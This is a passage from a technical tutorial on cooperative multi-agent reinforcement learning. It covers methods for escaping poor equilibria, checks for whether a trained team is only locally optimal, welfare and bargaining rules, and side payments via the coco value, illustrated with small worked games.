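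Repeated maximisation can also inflate the critic's estimates. When Christianos and colleagues applied the maximum after a single observed reward, the estimates rose far above the players' actual returns, and final performance suffered. Using 2, 5 or 10 observed rewards before each maximum fixed this in the foraging game. Using too many would defeat the purpose, because the critic would just learn how the partners behave now.

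### Choosing in turn during training

A player does not need to assume that its partner will match its action if the partner can see that action before choosing. Ye and colleagues use this idea in their two-stage transformation-and-distillation framework.

In the transformation stage, the players choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. The game becomes a Markov decision process whose state is the original state plus the actions chosen so far. The reward arrives after the last player chooses. With n players, each turn has a discount factor of γ^(1/n), so a full round still discounts later rewards by γ. The transformation multiplies every policy's value by the same constant, so the ranking of policies does not change.

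In the Climbing game, player 2 learns to answer A with A, and both B and C with B. Player 1 then faces payoffs of 11, 7 and 6 for A, B and C. Pareto Actor-Critic uses the same numbers, but here player 2's replies produce them. In the two-room game, player 2 learns to move whenever player 1 has moved, so player 1 can raise the return from 10 to 27 by changing only its own action.

In the distillation stage, each player trains a separate policy to imitate its part of the sequential policy without seeing the others' choices. Ye and colleagues prove that if a single-agent algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal policy in a Markov decision process, the framework will find a team-optimal policy in any team where everyone sees the state. This guarantee of global optimality depends on the conditions of the single-agent proof, including any requirement to explore enough.

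Distillation could lose the gains from the first stage if it is done carelessly. If the sequential policy uses the red and blue doors equally often, separate policies that copy these frequencies will sometimes choose mismatched doors, and the return will fall from 27 to about 24.5. The players avoid this loss if they settle on one deterministic joint policy before distillation. When players have different observations, distillation may reduce the return further, and the theorem no longer applies.

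Ye and colleagues built a version based on PPO and tested it with three runs per task. In the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, it always chose the outcome worth 8, while MAPPO settled on outcomes worth 0. It also beat MAPPO on four of the six StarCraft maps they highlighted, and beat HAPPO, which updates the players' policies one at a time, on five.

One of the maps was designed to contain a poor equilibrium. Three allied units face an enemy that explodes over a wide area, and they can prevent the explosion only if all three shoot at it instead of at a closer, weaker enemy. A unit that switches targets alone slows the team down without preventing the explosion. The new method escaped this equilibrium after about 4 million steps, but MAPPO never did. In simulated football, the method clearly beat MAPPO in the hardest of three scenarios. The separate policies performed about as well as the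 sequential one, although players in these games had only partial observations. These results date from 2022, so they do not show how the method compares with current methods.

The learning problem grows with the number of players because later players have more earlier choices to take into account. In a team of ten with five actions each, the last player could face nearly 2 million combinations of earlier actions in each state. Ye and colleagues use an attention mechanism to focus the network on the most relevant earlier actions, but a proof that treats every combination separately does not cover this compression.

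Ding and colleagues reduced this burden in June 2025 by showing that each player needs to see only some of the earlier choices. They call the pattern of who sees whom an action-dependency graph. Their guarantee of a global optimum requires the long-run joint value to be a sum of terms that each involve two players.

The order of play strongly affects how many links the graph needs. Suppose a hub player interacts with nine others who do not interact with each other. If the hub chooses first, each of the others needs to see only the hub's action, which takes nine links. If the hub chooses last, every player needs to see all the earlier choices, which takes 45 links. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so Ding and colleagues use a greedy rule.

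Their proof covers a form of policy iteration that stores a separate action for every state and every combination of visible choices. It reaches a global optimum in finitely many steps, as long as the players do not keep switching between equally good actions. The long-run values must have the pairwise structure, not just the immediate rewards, because a joint action can affect the next state in a way that no sum of pairwise terms captures.

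In Ding and colleagues' one-step test games, both sparse and complete graphs led to the global optimum, while players who saw no earlier choices often stopped at a poor equilibrium. The gains were smaller when the researchers added the graphs to neural methods, with ten runs per task. On a simulated network of nine traffic lights, the graphs sped up learning but improved reward only marginally. On a difficult StarCraft map, a sparse graph improved QMIX and a complete graph made it worse, possibly because the complete graph needs more data. The researchers invented the StarCraft graph themselves, so the theorem does not explain that improvement.

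Unlike the distilled policies, these policies still depend on other players' actions after training. If everyone sees the state and the policies are deterministic, each player can compute the earlier players' actions itself. Otherwise, the players have to communicate at every step, and each may have to wait for those before it.

### Giving less weight to bad outcomes

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025) rates an action between its average and best-case returns. It uses the entropic value, (1/β) log E[e^(β × return)], where the expectation is over the partners' actions. As β increases, this value approaches the highest return that could occur.

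Against a random partner in the Climbing game, both players prefer A once β exceeds about 0.125. But this threshold depends on the partner's behaviour. If player 2 chooses A only 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C, player 1 prefers A only when β exceeds about 0.4. With Pareto Actor-Critic, a player would prefer A in both cases.

The paper proves that, if play can start in every state, a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point of this objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. This implies that training can still stop at a poor equilibrium, and the paper does not prove convergence to the team optimum. If both players in the two-room game always stay, neither ever sees the other move, so risk-seeking has no good outcome to weight more heavily. Risk-seeking can change which equilibrium the players reach from a random start, but it cannot move them out of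 an equilibrium where they no longer explore.

One experiment used a small grid in which the best position carries a penalty of 10 if one player strays from it. With exact values, ordinary learners spent most of their time at a safer but worse equilibrium, while risk-seeking learners spent most of theirs at the best position. In the other experiment, two players tilted a table to keep a ball centred. The results table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return over ten runs.

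| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.04 | 169.2 ± 1.6 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.01 | 168.6 ± 2.0 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.003 | 168.1 ± 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 ± 2.0 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 167.1 ± 4.1 |

Hysteretic Q-learning, an older optimistic method, lowers its estimates more slowly than it raises them. The best risk-seeking version beat it by 1.3 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence of an advantage. The paper leaves combining its approach with MAPPO and QMIX to future work, so these results do not show how well the approach would work in large neural systems.

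The method takes little computation because each player needs only its own actions and the shared reward. But this also means a player cannot tell whether a low reward came from a partner's mistake or from chance, so random rewards or transitions can mislead it.

Lenient learning is meant to avoid this by making players optimistic only at first. In the version that Wei and Luke tested in 2016, every action has a temperature that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the player takes that action. With the default settings, a player initially accepts only about 2% of results that would lower its estimate of the action's value. After taking the action about 1,100 times, it accepts 99% of such results, so its estimate ends up averaging over lucky and unlucky outcomes. By then, its partner has ideally stopped acting at random.

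Wei and Luke compared seven methods that stored their values in tables. Distributed Q-learning, which never lowers an estimate, ranked first in the ordinary Climbing game but fourth when every payoff was random with the same average. Lenient learning rose from fourth to first, although no method solved the random version completely. The best setting for how long lenient learning stays lenient varied widely between games. If leniency fades too soon, the partner's exploration still makes a good action look bad, and if it fades too late, random payoffs distort the estimates.

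### Policies that can explore several options at once

Neural policies for continuous actions, such as how hard a robot pushes, often use a Gaussian distribution, which is centred on a single action. Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) show in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can prevent a team from finding its best policy.

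In Zhang and colleagues' example, a player gets small bonuses for actions near −0.5 and 0.5, and a penalty for moving away from 0. Actions near −0.5 also have at most a 0.5% chance of leading to a very large reward. A flexible policy can put probability on both bonus regions and eventually find the large reward. A Gaussian policy centred on 0 cannot cover both regions without also covering everything in between, so it narrows around 0 instead. For a specified start and learning rate, they prove that the Gaussian policy finds the large reward with probability at most 0.45. If n players must all succeed, the bound is 0.45ⁿ, or about one in 3,000 for ten players.

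Zhang and colleagues' remedy, published in May 2026, gives each player a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. The model turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections and can represent several separate clusters of good actions. Training a diffusion model normally requires examples from the desired distribution, but a learning player has no such examples. Zhang and colleagues instead draw actions from the current policy and give more weight to those with higher estimated returns.

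The method had the highest average return on seven of eight tasks, with three runs per task. HASAC, an earlier method that encourages varied behaviour, was the strongest baseline on the five tasks below. The figures are the highest averages reached during training.

| Task | Diffusion | HASAC |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft-style battle, 3 against 5 | 2.00 | 0.86 |
| StarCraft-style battle, 6 against 8 | 1.97 | 0.77 |
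| Two robot hands passing an object | 669 | 532 |
| Four-legged robot controlled by four players | 6,460 | 6,409 |
| Communication task (closer to zero is better) | −10.35 | −9.59 |

The gap of 51 points on the four-legged robot is small compared with the standard deviations of 242 and 162 across runs. The gains in the battles are much larger, and a further test links them to the policy class. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the policies in the smaller battle, from diffusion models to Gaussians, the return stopped rising at about 0.65. In the task with the robot hands, diffusion policies took about 40% longer per training step than Gaussian policies and roughly twice as long to choose an action, though still less than a millisecond.

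The theory guarantees only an approximate Nash equilibrium. With exact updates in a finite game, the average squared gain from deviating shrinks in proportion to n/K, where K is the number of updates, and errors in the diffusion models add a term that grows with n². Each player still judges its actions by their average return over its partners' current behaviour. A diffusion model can keep several actions probable for longer, but players who began the Climbing game by choosing at random would average −6.33 for A and 3.67 or 1.67 for C, depending on the player, so their first updates would still move them towards C.

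## Checking whether a trained joint policy is only locally optimal

A learning curve flattens both when the players reach the team optimum and when they get stuck short of it, as they do if both players in the two-room game always stay. Five checks can help distinguish these cases. They are ordered roughly from least to most work, except for the last, pairing players from separate training runs, which takes little work once those runs exist. Most of the checks can reveal a poor optimum but cannot rule one out.

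### Retraining one player

The cheapest check is to measure the Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by changing policy alone:

gap(π) = max over i of [ max over πᵢ′ of Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

One can estimate the Nash gap by retraining each player in turn while the others stay frozen, recording how much that player's return rises, and keeping the largest gain. Some researchers add up the gains instead, a measure that Garrido-Merchán lists as NashConv. If ten players could each gain 1, the Nash gap is 1 but NashConv is 10.

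A positive gap proves that the joint policy is not an equilibrium and therefore not team-optimal, but a gap of zero proves only that it is an equilibrium. A smaller gap also doesn't mean a better policy. If both players in the two-room game move with probability 1/2 at each step, their return is 21.5 and the gap is 3.0, because either player alone could raise the return to 24.5 by always moving. If both always stay, the gap is 0 but the return is 10.

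In a large game, retraining may find a good reply but miss the best one, so the measured gain is only a lower bound on the gap. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) tested how far the measured gain can fall below the true figure, using two-player games with opposed interests for which the exact answer was known. In a small poker game, a neural network found 86% of the possible gain against a random player. In a larger poker game, it found 99% against a random player but only 69% against one that always called. A hand-written poker heuristic found 65% against the random player and 99% against the caller. Trying several ways of finding a reply and keeping the largest gain is therefore safer.

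A drop in how much learned opponents win can also be ambiguous. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of a program that plays Liar's Poker, learned opponents won about 1.0 per round against an early version of the program and about 0.25 against later ones. The later versions may have had fewer weaknesses, or the opponents, which were small networks, may have missed them. The study therefore treats its figure as a lower bound on how much an opponent could win.

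Noise can also make the estimate too high. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) trains a reply for 600 episodes, compares it with several scripted strategies, and keeps the best. It evaluates each scripted strategy over only 10 episodes, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good that strategy is. Evaluating the chosen reply again on fresh episodes removes this bias. The study also records negative gains as zero. A player can always keep its old policy, so a clearly negative gain means that the retraining failed, and that failure is worth reporting.

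The retrained player must see only the information it will have when the policy is used. In Garrido-Merchán's example of two rescuers, with a penalty of 2 for splitting up, the pair earns 0 on average if both always go left. A rescuer who retrains using only its own signal can raise this to 2. If the training program also reveals where the victim is, the gain appears to be 4, but the rescuer can't achieve that in practice.

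### Retraining groups

If both players in the two-room game always stay, retraining either one alone doesn't raise the shared return, but retraining both together raises it by 17. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (2023) generalises this test to groups of k players. In a team, a joint policy is a k-strong Nash equilibrium if no group of k players can raise the shared return by changing their policies together. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when k = 1 and the global optimum when k is the number of players.

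Testing every group of exactly k players also covers the smaller groups, because some members can keep their old policies. But the number of groups grows quickly:

| Players | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | about 10¹⁵ |

Each test also becomes harder as the group grows, because there are more joint actions to compare.

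How the group retrains matters as much as its size. If the two players who always stay restart from their current policies and each follow their own gradient, they will keep staying, and the test will show a gain of zero. A single controller that chooses both players' actions would find the gain of 17. If the players must later act separately, the test also needs to check that they can carry out the controller's policy without it.

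When players interact only with their neighbours, many pairs need no test. If two players do not affect each other's contribution to the long-run return, the gain from changing both is the sum of the gains from changing each, so the pair can gain only if one of them could gain alone. Fifty players in a line form 1,225 pairs, but only 49 of those are neighbours. *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (2025) describes MGM-2, an algorithm that uses this idea for problems with a single decision. Players pair up with neighbours, look for the best joint change, and continue until no pair can improve the result.

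A joint policy that passes the test for pairs may still be far from optimal. In the minimum-effort game with ten players, suppose everyone chooses an effort of 0. If up to nine of them raise their effort to 10, the lowest effort is still 0 and each player who raised it loses 10. All 1,022 groups of one to nine players therefore pass the test, although all ten players would gain 10 each if they raised their effort to 10 together.

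Retraining agents in pairs is most useful for teams that share one policy, because retraining one member alone gains nothing once the shared policy is a local optimum. For example, retraining the two coin-tossing taxis as a pair would raise their payoff from 1.5 to 2.

### Comparing the team with a planner

Retraining can find a better joint policy, but to show that little improvement is possible, we need an upper bound on the team's best return. A planner who sees everything and controls every player could copy any joint policy that the team can carry out, so the planner's best return is at least as high as the team's. If the trained team comes within 1% of the planner's best return, it is also within 1% of the team optimum.

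The planner's value must come from a calculation that cannot underestimate it. Training a central controller with a neural network does not qualify, because the controller may itself get stuck. Value iteration does qualify if it starts too high. In the two-room game, no return can exceed 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, so we can start with 30 for both rooms:

1. In the first sweep, staying in room one is worth 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28 and moving is worth 27, so the bound for room one falls to 28.
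2. In the second sweep, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 28 = 26.2 and moving is still worth 27, so the bound falls to 27.

Every sweep gives a valid bound, so the calculation can stop early. Here the bound is exact after two sweeps, and it shows that always staying falls 17 short of the optimum.

In that game both players see the state, so the whole gap is due to a poor optimum. When the players have less information than the planner, some or all of the gap may be impossible to close. If the penalty for splitting up is 20, no joint policy earns the two rescuers more than 0. A trained pair that earned 0 would still look poor next to a planner who saw both signals and earned 6, or one who knew where the victim was and earned 10. Anand and Karmarkar make the same point about a central agent that can see only some of its team. Such an agent can neither learn nor use an optimal policy that depends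 on everyone's state.

Giving the planner less information tightens the bound but makes it harder to compute. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024) reports that a planner who always sees the state gives too loose a bound, while one who sees only the players' pooled observations may have to consider a number of situations that grows exponentially with the length of the game. The paper instead uses a planner who learns the true state at regular intervals. On a standard problem in which robots push boxes for up to 100 steps, this bound showed that the paper's policies were within 1% of the optimum.

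If no useful bound is available, designers can still test their training method on games small enough to solve exactly. In 2021 Sokota and colleagues did this with six tiny card games, averaging over 32 runs. Independent Q-learning solved three, and an actor-critic method solved one. Q-learning by an imaginary coordinator who used only public information solved all six. Such a test can show that a method tends to get stuck, but success on tiny games is weak evidence that the method will succeed on a large one.

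### Restarting from different points

Training the whole team again from a different starting point may lead to a better optimum. If each run finds the best joint policy with probability p, and the runs are independent, at least one of m runs finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

The lowest success rate for a single run in the GAMUT coordination games was 0.24. At that rate, the probability that at least one of ten independent runs succeeds would be 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or about 0.94. With 17 runs, it would be 0.99.

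This calculation requires the value of p for the specific game, and an average over many games can be misleading. Suppose p is 0.48 in half the games and 0 in the other half. The average is still 0.24, but ten runs would find the best policy in only about half the games.

We usually don't know p, and all the runs may end with the same return. We can then ask how often training could reach a better optimum without any of these runs finding it. If a better optimum attracts 26% of runs, ten runs will all miss it about 5% of the time. Ten runs that agree are therefore good evidence only against a better optimum that attracts more than about a quarter of runs. Three runs, a common number in the experiments on neural methods, are good evidence only against one that attracts more than about 63%.

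Even this reasoning covers only the starting points that the runs use. In the two-room game, if every run starts with both players moving less than 5% of the time, every run ends with both players staying and a return of 10, even if there are a thousand runs. Changing a neural network's random seed changes its initial parameters, but its initial policy usually remains close to uniform, so runs with different seeds may all begin in the same region.

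Restarts can help very little in that case. In Zhang and colleagues' example with Gaussian policies, ten players have at most about a one in 3,000 chance of finding the large reward in each run, so even a thousand restarts would have at most a 0.29 probability of finding it. Varying the starting policies would be better, for example by making a different action likely for each player in each run. Another option is to start from a joint policy produced by a planner. If the players keep that policy and it earns a higher reward than the policies from earlier runs, those runs were stuck at a local optimum.

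### Pairing players from separate runs

In cross-play, player 1 from one run plays with player 2 from another. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a small team game that shows why two successful runs can fail together:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
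| **Player 1: B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 1: C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One run may settle on A and another on B. A and B are tied team optima, like the red and blue doors, and each earns 2, but a player from one run and a player from the other earn −2 together. If half of all runs settle on A and half on B, players paired at random earn 0 on average. They would earn 1 if every run settled on C.

A low cross-play score therefore shows that the runs learned incompatible conventions, which matters if the players will meet partners from outside their own run, but it is not evidence of a poor optimum. A high score does not show that the runs are optimal, because players from any two runs that always stay in room one score as well together as with their original partners. Cross-play exposes a poor optimum if a mixed pair earns more than either original pair. For example, if player 1 always moves in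 one run and player 2 always moves in another, while their partners always stay, both original pairs earn 0 but the two movers earn 27 together.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to avoid arbitrary conventions. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings of states and actions that leave the game unchanged. During training, each player sees a randomly relabelled version of the game, so it cannot rely on its partner to break a tie in a particular way. Suppose two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Ordinary training settles on one of the nine, and players from separate runs then match about one time in nine. Other-Play settles on the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that relabelling leaves in place.

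Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and must rely on a limited supply of hints. The symmetries the designers specified were the ways of swapping the card colours. The table gives each method's average scores over 12 trained models.

| Method | Partner from the same run | Partner from another run |
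|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary training, plus predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, plus the same predictions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores within a run are nearly identical, so the differences in cross-play can't be detected from them. Other-Play was less successful with three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play's score fell from 23.98 within a run to 17.36 across runs.

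More recently, Forkel and colleagues nearly closed the gap in Hanabi between scores within a training run and scores across runs. They used independent PPO, a standard method, with a larger entropy bonus, which rewards players during training for spreading probability over their actions. After training, the players always take their most probable action. With a bonus coefficient of 0.01, two-player teams scored 24.51 within a run and 15.45 across runs. With 0.05, they scored 24.48 and 24.45. Four-player teams scored 24.59 within a run and only 0.31 across runs with the smaller bonus, and 24.34 and 24.10 with the larger one.

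Forkel and colleagues prove that, for tabular policies following exact gradients, a large enough bonus leads every starting point to the same joint policy. The runs then agree even if that policy is poor. In one example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send one of two signals, give up 8 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. With a bonus large enough to make the runs agree, Alice ends the game for 1 point, although showing the animal would earn 2 without any convention and using an agreed signal would earn 10.

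The same difficulty arises in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where the bonus closed the gap only when it was too large for the players to learn effectively. In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported much better results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, using language models that write a policy as a program, test it with copies of itself, and revise it. In a nine-card version of Yokai with imperfect memory, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.1 within a run and 6.9 across runs, while Other-Play scored 0. In one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to form a convention as they play, the scores were 174 and 172, and no earlier method in the comparison had scored above 6 across runs.

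Runs of one language model share weights, so their agreement could partly reflect shared tendencies. Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by different model families were also compatible, which makes shared weights less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers still regard good cross-play between runs as necessary but not sufficient for working with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, the programs alone scored below the strongest trained methods.

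Separate runs of the same code may also agree more than runs of code written by separate teams would. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training Other-Play for Yokai with 11 versions of the code. Players averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, so the details of the code made no clear difference. The study covers one game and one method, and it left out versions that performed poorly within a run.

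Wolski and colleagues also warn against treating every pair of runs as a separate observation. Eight runs form 28 pairs, but if three of the runs were weak, 18 pairs would include at least one weak run. They recommend using each run in only one pair when estimating the error, which leaves four independent pairs.

### What to report

A report of a trained team should state:

- **The target.** A team optimum, an equilibrium and a convention that works with strangers require different checks.
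- **Every run's return**, with the number of runs and how their starting policies differed. An average can hide a few runs that did much better.
- **The largest gain from retraining one player**, how long the retraining lasted, and whether the same procedure finds a known weakness in a deliberately poor policy.
- **The largest group retrained together**, how many groups of that size were left untested, and whether one controller chose the group's actions.
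- **An upper bound on the return**, with the information that the planner had and the players lacked. If there is no bound, the report should say that the distance from the team optimum is unknown.
- **Cross-play scores**, including the worst pair, if the players may have to work with partners from outside their own run.

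## Choosing a joint policy when interests conflict

If room two gives player 1 a reward of 5 per step and player 2 only 0.5, the overlap test finds no team-optimal policy. Moving together returns 45 to player 1 and 4.5 to player 2, while staying together forever returns 10 to each. Player 1 therefore prefers that both move, and player 2 prefers that both stay. The methods for teams all need a shared target, so someone has to choose one before they can be applied here.

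### The Pareto frontier

A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy dominates it. The returns of all the Pareto-optimal joint policies make up the Pareto frontier. To find it in this game, suppose a shared lottery sends both players to room two with probability w and otherwise has them stay forever. Their expected returns are

V₁ = 10 + 35w and V₂ = 10 − 5.5w.

As w goes from 0 to 1, these returns trace a straight line from (10, 10) to (45, 4.5). This line is the whole frontier because the players' only other option in room one is to mismatch, which wastes a step. They can also reach points on the line by waiting. Staying for six steps and then moving gives about (28.6, 7.1), the same as a lottery with w = 0.9⁶.

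Along the frontier, player 1 gains about 6.4 for every 1 that player 2 loses. Moving therefore maximizes a weighted sum of their returns unless player 2's weight is more than about 6.4 times player 1's. In a team, the same joint policy is best under all weights, but here "globally optimal" is undefined until someone chooses the weights, which the game doesn't specify.

### Welfare functions and bargaining solutions

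A welfare function combines the players' returns into a single number to maximise. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, list four standard rules for choosing an outcome. Three of them measure each player's gain over a fallback, which is what the player gets if the players fail to agree. If players who fail to agree mismatch forever, the fallback is 0 for each, and the rules choose as follows:

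| Rule | What it looks for | Chance of moving, w | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the largest sum of returns | 1 | (45, 4.5) |
| Nash | the largest product of the players' gains | 0.77 | (36.8, 5.8) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the same fraction of each player's largest possible gain | 0.59 | (30.5, 6.8) |
| Egalitarian | the largest gain for whoever gains least | 0 | (10, 10) |

All four outcomes are Pareto-optimal, so pointing out waste can't decide between them.

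The joint policy chosen can depend on the fallback as well as the rule. If the players will stay in room one unless they agree to something else, the fallback is (10, 10). Any lottery that includes moving then makes player 2 worse off, so no agreement makes both players better off than staying. The three rules that use the fallback therefore select staying, while the utilitarian rule, which does not use it, still selects moving.

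The choice can also depend on the units in which rewards are measured. If player 2's rewards are recorded in a unit one tenth the size, they are all multiplied by ten, so staying becomes (10, 100) and moving becomes (45, 45). Maximising the sum now selects staying and maximising the smaller return selects moving, although only the unit has changed. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose the same lottery as before because they don't compare one player's units with another's. However, in Stastny and colleagues' comparison, the Nash rule can make a player worse off when the available payoffs improve, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice between two outcomes can depend on a third. Each of the four rules lacks at least one of the properties they list.

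A planner who controls all the players can usually carry out the chosen rule easily. If the players have the same discount factor, maximising a weighted sum of their returns means solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The other rules may need randomisation, which never helps when there is only one return to maximise. For example, the Nash outcome lies strictly between the outcomes of the two deterministic policies. The players can reach it by flipping a shared biased coin at each step, so that both move with probability about one quarter.

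Machine-learning papers often choose the rule through their definition of the objective. Jin, Wei and Montana (2024), in *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, define the collective objective as the sum of all agents' returns, which is the utilitarian rule, and train agents to pursue it by exchanging suggested actions instead of rewards. In the two-room game, an agent acting for player 2 under that objective would give up 5.5 of its user's 10 so that player 1 could gain 35. The user might accept this in return for a payment, or if the roles would be reversed next time, but the objective requires neither.

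### Cooperative agents that disagree about fairness

Stastny and colleagues study agents that are trained separately by different people and meet only after deployment. Each agent may be willing to cooperate and may follow an impartial rule, one that would give the same result if the players swapped places. The agents can still fail to cooperate if their rules differ.

Suppose player 1's agent maximises the sum of the two returns and player 2's agent maximises the smaller of the two. The first always moves, the second always stays, and both get 0. Self-interest isn't the cause, because both would still get 0 if each designer had picked the rule that favours the other player. The first agent would then stay and the second would move.

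Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and they expect it mainly in asymmetric games. In a symmetric game, such as the ordinary battle of the sexes, a fair coin that both players can see gives them equal returns without wasting anything, and every impartial rule accepts it. They then change the payoffs to (4, 1) if both players choose the first action, (2, 2) if both choose the second, and 0 for a mismatch. Maximising the sum of the payoffs now selects the first outcome, maximising the smaller payoff selects the second, and the Nash rule, with a fallback of 0, selects a coin toss between them.

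They tested the idea with two learning methods. One accounts for how a partner's learning will respond. The other trains a cooperative policy for a chosen welfare function and punishes a partner who defects. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious cooperative outcome, agents from separate runs typically cooperated. In two asymmetric games, agents from separate runs did slightly worse together if they had the same welfare function and much worse if they had different ones. In the asymmetric coin game, the punishing agents sometimes punished partners for following a different welfare function, as if they had defected.

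One remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. An agent that notices its partner following a different welfare function picks again from its own set, and punishes only actual defection. In the repeated matrix game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets did not overlap. The same approach would work fairly well in the two-room game. If both agents accept either moving or staying, and each picks one at random at every step until they match, their expected returns are about (25, 6.6). Flipping a shared coin would instead give them (27.5, 7.25), so the mismatches reduce each agent's expected return by less than a tenth.

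However, a partner can exploit flexibility. If player 1's agent accepts both outcomes and player 2's accepts only staying, they will stay. Each designer therefore has a reason to make their agent accept fewer outcomes, and if both do so, the agents may get 0 again. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between exploitability and robustness, which their method does not remove.

### Payments that restore a common interest

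The players may not have to choose between the two outcomes if one can pay the other. Suppose player 1 pays player 2 an amount t at every step in room two, so the rewards there become 5 − t and 0.5 + t. Moving beats staying for a player whose reward in room two is more than 10/9, so both prefer to move if

11/18 < t < 35/9, or roughly 0.61 < t < 3.89.

For any t in this range, moving together is the only entry that appears on both players' lists for room one, so the game with payments is a common-interest game. With t = 2.25, each player gets 2.75 per step in room two, and the game is a team game. The methods for finding a team-optimal policy then apply unchanged.

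The players still have to settle on t. At one end of the range, player 1 keeps nearly all the gain from moving, and at the other end player 2 does. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, propose a way to settle it called the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value. For two players with payoffs X and Y, it has two parts:

- The cooperative part is half the largest total payoff that the players could earn together, and each player gets this amount.
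- The competitive part comes from an imaginary game in which player 1 tries to make (X − Y)/2 as large as possible and player 2 tries to make it as small as possible. Player 1 receives the value of this game and player 2 pays it.

In one of their examples, player 1 can give up $1 so that player 2 gains $101. The largest total is $100, so the cooperative part is $50 each. In the competitive game, player 1 would refuse to act, so the difference between the players' payoffs is zero. Player 1 therefore acts, player 2 pays player 1 $51, and both end up with $50.

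For a stochastic game with two players and one discount factor, the same idea gives

V₁(s) = ½[C(s) + D(s)] and V₂(s) = ½[C(s) − D(s)].

C(s) is the largest total return from state s. D(s) is the value of a stochastic game in which player 1 tries to maximise the difference between the two returns and player 2 tries to minimise it.

From room one, C is 49.5. D is 0, because the players always earn the same amount in room one and player 2 can keep them both there. Each player's coco value is therefore 24.75. From room two, C is 55 and D is 45, which gives values of 50 and 5. The players already earn those returns there, so neither pays the other in room two. Player 1 pays a lump sum of 45 − 24.75 = 20.25 on the step when they both move to room two. This is worth the same as 2.25 per step in room two, but it is paid at the move because player 2 loses all its bargaining power on going through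 the door.

The split is equal because player 2 can refuse. If player 1 alone could move the pair to room two, D from room one would be 40.5, the coco values would be (45, 4.5), and player 2 would get no payment. A coco value is fair in that it reflects each player's strategic position, but it doesn't necessarily protect whoever is worse off.

Players can also learn these values. *Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) extended the coco value to stochastic games and gave a variant of Q-learning that provably converges to it. Where ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, the variant uses the coco value of that state's table of estimates. With two players, the problem separates into learning C, as a team would, and learning D, as two opponents would. Neither part requires the players to choose among several equilibria.

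The method assumes that players can make binding agreements and side payments. Without enforcement, both ways of paying can fail in the two-room game. If player 1 promises 2.25 per step in room two, it has no reason to pay once they arrive, because nothing player 2 does there has any effect. Player 2 can foresee this and stay in room one. If player 1 pays the lump sum first, player 2 can take it and refuse to move. An outside party could solve both problems by holding the money and releasing it only when the players enter room two.

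Payments also need a common currency, in which a unit lost by one player is worth the same as a unit gained by the other. And a player may not want the agreement, because its coco value can be lower than its payoff at an equilibrium, as Kalai and Kalai note. In the two-room game, for example, player 1 gets 45 at the equilibrium where both always move and only 24.75 under the coco value.

Private information makes enforcement harder. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport and a beach. One knows the weather forecast but earns only $0.20 per hot dog, while the other earns $2. Acting separately, they make $98.30 in total on average. If the informed seller shares the forecast and always takes the worse location, they make $182, but the informed seller's profit falls from $10.30 to $7. The coco value divides the $182 into $55 for the informed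 seller and $127 for the other. Kalai and Kalai build a partnership in which honest disclosure is in both players' interest, but it requires that the players can assess one another's actual payoffs or abilities afterwards.

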